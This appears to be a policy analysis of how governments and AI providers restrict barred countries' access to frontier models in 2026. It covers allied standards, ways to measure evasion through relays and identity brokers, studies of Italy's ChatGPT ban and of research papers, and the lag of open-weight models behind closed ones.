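The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) process is slow and can harm legitimate customers. A full round of evaluations has taken about ten years, during which several generations of AI models would be released and replaced. Banks sometimes drop whole groups of customers from FATF-listed countries because checking them costs more than they bring in, and AI providers would have the same incentive. A standard for AI models would need short reviews, perhaps every year, focused on measurable results such as how many test accounts got past the controls.

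#### Unilateral rules with reach abroad

The November 2026 rule on rented computing power was made without anyone else's agreement, although it also binds data centre operators abroad. A government can act alone like this within weeks, and foreign companies have a strong reason to comply as long as they need American chips.

The same approach would work less well for identity brokers and shell companies, which don't need anything from the United States that it could easily withhold. The United States could also demand customer data that foreign firms' own privacy laws forbid them to share. Support for the November rule was apparently weak even within Washington. WilmerHale reports that BIS described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. A rule that rests on one administration's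 view gives foreign companies a weak reason to invest in checks.

Wassenaar looks like the worst fit of these forms because a barred country has a veto. The most promising arrangement is probably a small group of countries that have providers. They would write the definitions and checks together, offer a licence exception to other countries that adopt them, and review every participating country yearly. This arrangement would depend heavily on the United States because the main providers are American, but the events of 2026 have made it harder for allies to rely on American promises.

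### Allies among those shut out

The American order of 12 June, which made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide, came three days before the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes the allies as arriving unsettled, and says the cut-off strengthened the case for European technology independent of the United States.

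French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist". Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), an AP report, also reports his warning that American companies could lose value if they suddenly switch off access. He promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed. But he said that democracies ultimately want to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes, so he accepted the purpose of an allied standard.

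The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, a Reuters report in Japan Today. Companies would be easier for Washington to vet, but if they were approved individually, an allied government would get little credit for enforcing the rules. Approving whole countries would give governments a reason to tighten their checks.

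After Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restriction at the end of June, Anthropic continued plans to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The EU was still negotiating for access. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes a Commission spokesman who welcomed the prospect of closer talks but said the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted partners to apply similar standards together "rather than having something that gets imposed". His position is close to an offer to enforce a standard if the UAE helps to write it.

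The US government instead kept deciding access case by case. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies could join a "trusted partner" programme to get the most advanced models before their public release, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found that how the programme worked was unclear to people outside the administration, and allied governments can't adopt the same criteria without knowing them.

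#### Britain's testing institute

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Mint cites a Politico report in which a senior American official explained that Washington wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. A British official confirmed the request and OpenAI declined to comment, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard.

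Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Britain therefore lost only part of its access, but that part was important because the Mythos models' hacking abilities had alarmed Washington in June.

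The United States had reversed the policy by 12 October, when Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute could test models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, also from Bloomberg, reports that the Telegraph attributed the change to Narayan's lobbying. Narayan credited conversations at a recent summit with King Charles. Neither account mentions anything Britain did to keep barred users away from the models. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

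#### The statements of September and November

On 21 September, 22 political leaders endorsed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", launched by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister. Signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore, according to Hindustan Times, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The leaders asked developers for mandatory testing before release. They also asked governments for common standards and a way to share reports of serious incidents, and asked UN members to explore a new international institution.

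The statement is not binding, and it has a different purpose from an access restriction. The signatories worried about AI systems that escape their safeguards and break into real computers, and they wanted countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluators. A UN institution might set useful standards for testing, but it would also include China and Russia, so it could hardly agree on a list of barred users.

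Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and plans to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. But the G20 includes China and Russia, which are not British allies, and President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

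The agreement closest to an allied standard so far is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, which the United States signed with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines sensitive technologies as goods, software, knowledge and other inputs to AI supply chains whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The signatories also reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" for protecting these technologies from undue access.

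A model's weights would probably meet this definition, but it is less clear whether using a hosted model would. American lawyers still dispute the same question. The declaration names no models or barred countries and requires no checks on customers. The phrase "respective policies" leaves each government with its own rules. The signatories proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience that could start work on a standard for model access.

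The list of signatories is more encouraging than the text because it includes Singapore. Singapore's cooperation could close routes that people already use, since Hong Kong users often sign up for Claude through Singapore addresses and Ant reportedly used a Singapore entity. Indonesia, where brokers recruit people to pass identity checks, did not sign.

China objected to the declaration. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). At the same time, the United States was preparing for talks with China about warning each other of AI safety problems and sharing methods for testing advanced systems. These talks may well be worthwhile, but an ally that had to lobby for its own testing access might wonder why it should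 disrupt its trade with China to help the United States.

#### What enforcement is worth to an ally

An ally will enforce a common standard if doing so improves its own access enough to justify the cost. Suppose access to American models is worth 100 to an ally each year and enforcement costs it 30. If enforcing the standard raises its chance of keeping access from 50% to 95%, the ally gains 45 on average, which is more than the cost. If enforcement raises the chance only to 70%, the ally gains 20 and is better off not enforcing.

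The June order treated countries with strict controls the same as those with none, so an ally would have gained no extra access by enforcing controls. Allies have other reasons to keep dangerous models away from hostile states, as Macron acknowledged, and several European governments joined Pax Silica in June while the order was still in force. But allies are also preparing to rely less on the United States. An executive at Cohere, which would benefit from that shift, told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and build alternatives where they could not.

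Washington could give allied governments a stronger reason to enforce the rules by promising that countries which meet the standard will keep access during an emergency, except for users Washington names. The promise would have to be in a published rule, with a notice period for withdrawing it, because Lutnick's letters of June 2026 left him free to change his mind at any time.

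## Measuring whether a restriction works and what it costs

Before a government pays to enforce a restriction, or an ally agrees to help, someone has to estimate how much it limits what barred users can do and how much it burdens everyone else. Evaders are hard to count because the successful ones look like ordinary customers, so a regulator has to rely on indirect measures, each of which can be misleading.

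The number of banned accounts is easy to publish but is a poor measure of whether a restriction works. Suppose the operator of an account pool keeps 1,000 accounts running and replaces each one the provider bans. If accounts last 30 days, the provider bans about 12,000 a year. If they last three days, it bans about 120,000, and the operator's costs rise, but he still has 1,000 accounts to sell from. The count would rise just as much if ten times as many operators entered the market. A fall in bans may mean that evaders have given up or that they have learned to pass the checks.

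### What a regulator could track

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Price of unauthorised access | What an evader pays to get in | Fraud and substituted models lower the price even where enforcement is strong |
| How long accounts survive | How quickly the provider finds evaders | An average over banned accounts leaves out the ones nobody caught |
| Volume one evader can sustain | Whether large-scale distillation is feasible | Some harms need only a few requests |
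| Delay imposed | How much later the barred group gets an ability | A shortage of chips can cause the same delay |
| False positives | How many permitted users the checks hit | Many wrongly blocked users never appeal |
| Lost lawful use | What permitted users stop doing | Some of them switch to another model and lose little |

To get a meaningful price, a regulator has to buy from a sample of relay services and work out what a genuine answer costs. Suppose a relay charges 10% of the official price per token, bills for twice the tokens the customer used, and sends only half of the requests to the advertised model. If the other answers are worthless to the customer, a genuine one costs 10% × 2 ÷ 0.5, or 40% of the official price. The regulator would also have to repeat these purchases, because relays change. In their first round of tests, Wu and colleagues found four relays that returned tool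 calls (requests for software to carry out an action) after the customer had disabled them. None did so in the second round, 11 to 18 days later.

The size of the relay market is a poor measure of evasion too. Zhang and colleagues point out that customers also use relays to avoid high official prices, so some of the demand would exist without any restriction.

An estimate of how long evaders' accounts survive can be too low if it counts only banned accounts. Suppose a regulator, with the provider's agreement, buys 100 accounts and uses them as evaders do. After 90 days, the provider has banned 60 of them, on average after ten days, and the other 40 still work. The average survival for all 100 is at least 42 days. Anthropic's claim that it banned some distillers within two hours has the same weakness, since it covers only accounts that Anthropic caught.

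A provider can estimate how many relay accounts it has missed by comparing two methods of detection. Suppose it finds 1,000 accounts through payment records and 800 through request patterns, and 200 accounts are on both lists. Payment records therefore caught a quarter of the accounts found through request patterns. If they caught a quarter of all relay accounts, there are about 4,000 in total, of which the provider has found 1,600 and missed about 2,400. The true total is higher if both methods tend to catch the same careless operators.

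Lost lawful use includes people who leave when asked for a passport, as well as those the provider wrongly bans. A provider could measure this loss by first introducing the check for a random half of its users. If 94% of the unchecked half and 91% of the checked half are still active a month later, the check drove away about 3% of users. Some of these will be evaders, the check's intended targets, so the test is most useful in countries where evasion is rare.

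### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Economists have studied the use people lost under an earlier ban. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept access, so researchers could compare them with Italian programmers before and after the block. They used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

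*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed 8,193 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release (a finished version of a program) fell by about half on the first two working days and then recovered. Only about 2.4% of these users published a release on a given day, so the fall meant roughly a dozen fewer Italians publishing each day. Broader measures of output did not change significantly.

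The same paper found that on the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on a 100-point index than predicted from the pattern in other EU countries. The increase faded over the next three days. Over the week, roughly a tenth more people than predicted used bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the Tor anonymity network. These figures show that people tried to get round the ban, but they don't measure how many regained access to ChatGPT.

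A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced this analysis with one of more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They found no significant effect on overall output in the first four working days. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record some work on the first two days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. Experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer bug reports and similar issues, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. One explanation Kreitmeir and Raschky offer is that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took a long time to fix.

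Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners. They studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, with the largest drop among beginners. Programmers also took up new programming languages 8.4% less often. When access returned, activities such as reviewing and discussing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

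The longer study is probably the better guide to a lasting restriction, because a project that takes weeks may show no effect within four days. Still, the disagreement about beginners suggests that the results depend heavily on the period studied and on how researchers define output. Programmers could also keep using other AI tools, including GitHub's own coding assistant, so none of these papers measures the effect of losing all AI help. Programmers now use models for far more of their work than they did in 2023, so losing access would probably harm their work more.

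Evasion also affects how to read the 6.4%. If half of the affected programmers had kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, an average loss of 6.4% would mean a loss of 12.8% for those who went without. Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs and switching to other models are unlikely to have changed their results much. A regulator would want both the average, which measures the effect of the ban as enforced, and the larger figure, which estimates its effect if nobody got round it.

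### ChatGPT in research papers

OpenAI's exclusion of China and Russia has lasted much longer than Italy's ban. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for the exclusion's effect in scientific writing. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a program to tell the two versions apart by their wording, such as the frequent use of "delve". They then ran the program on preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

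By August 2023 the program flagged ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. Chinese researchers might simply have wanted ChatGPT more, so the team also compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 percentage points higher in those without legal access. The team concluded that the restriction had been ineffective in science. A journal published the study in April 2025 (Price 2025, *Where There's a Will There's a Way*).

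This is good evidence that many researchers in China got access, but much weaker evidence that the restriction made no difference. The Asian comparison assumes that Chinese and South Korean scientists want the same amount of help with English. The full data also ran to March 2024, seven months after China's first major domestic chatbot opened to the public, and the program may have misclassified some of that chatbot's text as ChatGPT's. The team responds that the gap had appeared before the chatbot opened.

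The team also compared the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major rival, and found no significant difference between countries. But so few people were using ChatGPT for abstracts then that even a complete block would not have shown up. In biology and medicine, the program flagged roughly 3% of abstracts in those weeks, compared with about 2% before ChatGPT existed.

Polishing an abstract takes only a request or two, so these researchers are like the student who needs a few answers a day. At the time, OpenAI mainly checked for an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country. The results therefore provide little evidence about a laboratory that needs millions of answers, or about accounts that require a passport and a selfie. No one appears to have published a comparable study of the identity checks that Anthropic introduced in 2026.

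### Singapore's use of Claude

Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, according to Qian. Some of this use may be leakage from mainland China, where people can reach Claude through a VPN server in Singapore, as Qian herself has done. But the figure is only suggestive, because Singapore is also rich, hosts many software firms and regional headquarters, and has a population small enough for a modest number of heavy users to raise the average a lot. Qian doesn't give the level of use or say who the users were.

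Anthropic could test the explanation using China's holiday calendar. Most offices in mainland China close for about a week from 1 October, while Singapore's stay open. If use from Singapore addresses fell by 8% that week, and mainland developers normally cut their use by 40% during the holiday, mainland developers would account for about a fifth of use from Singapore addresses. This estimate would be somewhat too high if staff in Singapore also work less when their mainland colleagues are away.

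### What barred users can use instead

A restriction achieves less if the people it bars have a good alternative. All the Chinese university students interviewed for *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025) had used domestic models, and some had also used ChatGPT, for example through an account shared with someone studying abroad. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, so even a restriction that nobody gets round can keep an ability from people only until an open-weight model has it.

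The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Each finds a closed model that performed about as well as a given open-weight model and counts the months between the two releases.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The tests covered hacking, software, maths, science and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI's July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a newer model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares both models with closed ones, but only on hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison for GLM-5.3, using an index from the research organisation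 Epoch AI.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the estimate covers | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five areas, including hacking | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, software, science and maths | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking only | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

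It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025, so its July figure showed open-weight models catching up. But the later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2.

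The choice of test greatly affects the measured gap between models. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81% on a well-known public set of programming problems. The scores were 42% and 78% on CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language. Developers can train on public problems, deliberately or by accident, so an estimate based only on public tests may understate the lag.

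A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on CAISI's test of writing attacks against the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, while Anthropic's older Mythos Preview scored 57% with some safeguards off. AISI warns that its own estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match this jump as quickly as earlier ones.

The months gained are useful only if someone uses them. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Suppose defenders need three months to fix the flaws a new model can find, and open-weight models catch up after five. If the restriction holds for all five months, defenders finish with two months to spare. If attackers get into the closed model after one month, they have two months to exploit the flaws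 before defenders finish fixing them.

The lag also limits what stricter enforcement can add. A laboratory that can collect 500,000 answers a day needs 20 days to collect ten million. If enforcement cuts its volume to 50,000 a day, it needs 200 days, or more than six months. By then, on most of these estimates, an open-weight model would be about as good as the one the laboratory was copying, so cutting the volume further would achieve little.

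A perfect restriction could, however, gain more than the four to eight months in the table. If part of Chinese laboratories' progress comes from distillation, a restriction that stops it will also delay the next open-weight models. The length of that extra delay depends on how much distillation has contributed, which outsiders don't know.

### Whether restriction is worth its cost

If distillation is the main worry, a restriction may be worthwhile even if it only makes copying slower and more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives this view some support. It reports that Zhipu allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips, and that DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with American defences against distillation. It cites an estimate from September that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and suggests the gap could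 grow to nine months.

These reports can't show how much of the change came from limits on access to models. The rule on rented chips, Anthropic's new defences and a jump in the abilities of American models all came within a few months. The method behind the index that Tom's Hardware uses to compare current models had also just changed, which lowered the Chinese models' position slightly. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

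The purpose of a longer lead is also unclear. One argument is that it would let American companies slow down and work on safety without falling behind. But *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. If no lead ever feels large enough, the companies won't slow down to work on safety.

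Critics often object that restriction creates a criminal market and hides users from the people who monitor for danger. Qian argues that a developer avoiding a regional block and a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could hide behind the same relay. The harm also spreads beyond AI, because brokers who collect faces and documents to pass a provider's identity checks can resell them to people who open fraudulent bank accounts.

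Some of this trade would survive without a restriction. Identity brokers served customers of cryptocurrency exchanges before AI companies checked anyone's identity, and relays would still attract people who want a discount. But lawful access would probably draw many harmless customers away from relays. Suppose relays have 100,000 customers, 50 of them dangerous, or one in 2,000. If 95% of the harmless customers switched to lawful access, about one in 100 of those still using relays would be dangerous, and the provider could directly monitor the customers who had switched. The drawback is that a laboratory could also buy access openly, though under its own name.

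Stricter enforcement could hide users in another way, by moving them to open-weight models that nobody monitors. These models may also be more willing to help an attacker. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved writing working exploits, the model refused none of them, although it refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. This objection is strongest where the open-weight model is nearly as good as the restricted one. If the restricted model is far better at hacking, keeping a criminal away from it may matter more than being able to monitor him.

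The other main objection is that restrictions push customers and allies towards Chinese models. According to National Law Review, by mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. The article says their attractions include freedom from an American "off switch", low prices and the option to download them. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper, open alternative.

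OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they overstate the Chinese share of the whole market if there are many such customers. Price could also explain much of the shift. AISI estimates that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

The objection also applies much more to some restrictions than to others. Anthropic's refusal to serve a laboratory in Beijing gives a hospital in Lyon little reason to switch providers. The hospital has a much stronger reason after an order like that of June 2026, which shut out every foreigner without warning. Governments could mostly avoid driving customers away by keeping the barred group narrow and stable. This is harder to avoid in China itself, since every developer who gives up on Claude is a potential customer for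 Zhipu or DeepSeek.

### Evidence that would decide between these views

If distillation matters as much as Anthropic claims, Chinese models should now improve more slowly at the skills the company says laboratories copied, such as programming and tool use, than at skills they had less reason to copy. A shortage of chips would slow progress in both, so an equal slowdown would make chips the more likely cause. Evaluators could measure both rates of improvement by giving unpublished tests to models trained before and after the October defences.

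Anthropic could test the claim about criminal markets with a six-month trial that opens one model to verified customers in Hong Kong. It could count how many known relay accounts lose traffic and track the price of a rented identity. If most of the relay traffic remained, discounts were probably the main attraction and the restriction caused little of the trade. Hong Kong may be a poor guide to the mainland, where China's internet filter would still hinder access.

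The June shutdown offers a way to test the argument about allies. American customers lost the two models too, but only foreign customers learned that they could lose access again because of their nationality. Cloud platforms that sell both American and Chinese models could compare how much of their spending each group moved to Chinese models over the following six months. If foreign firms moved 12% and similar American firms moved 9%, fear of another cut-off would explain at most about three points of the foreign firms' shift, and price or the interruption itself would explain the rest.
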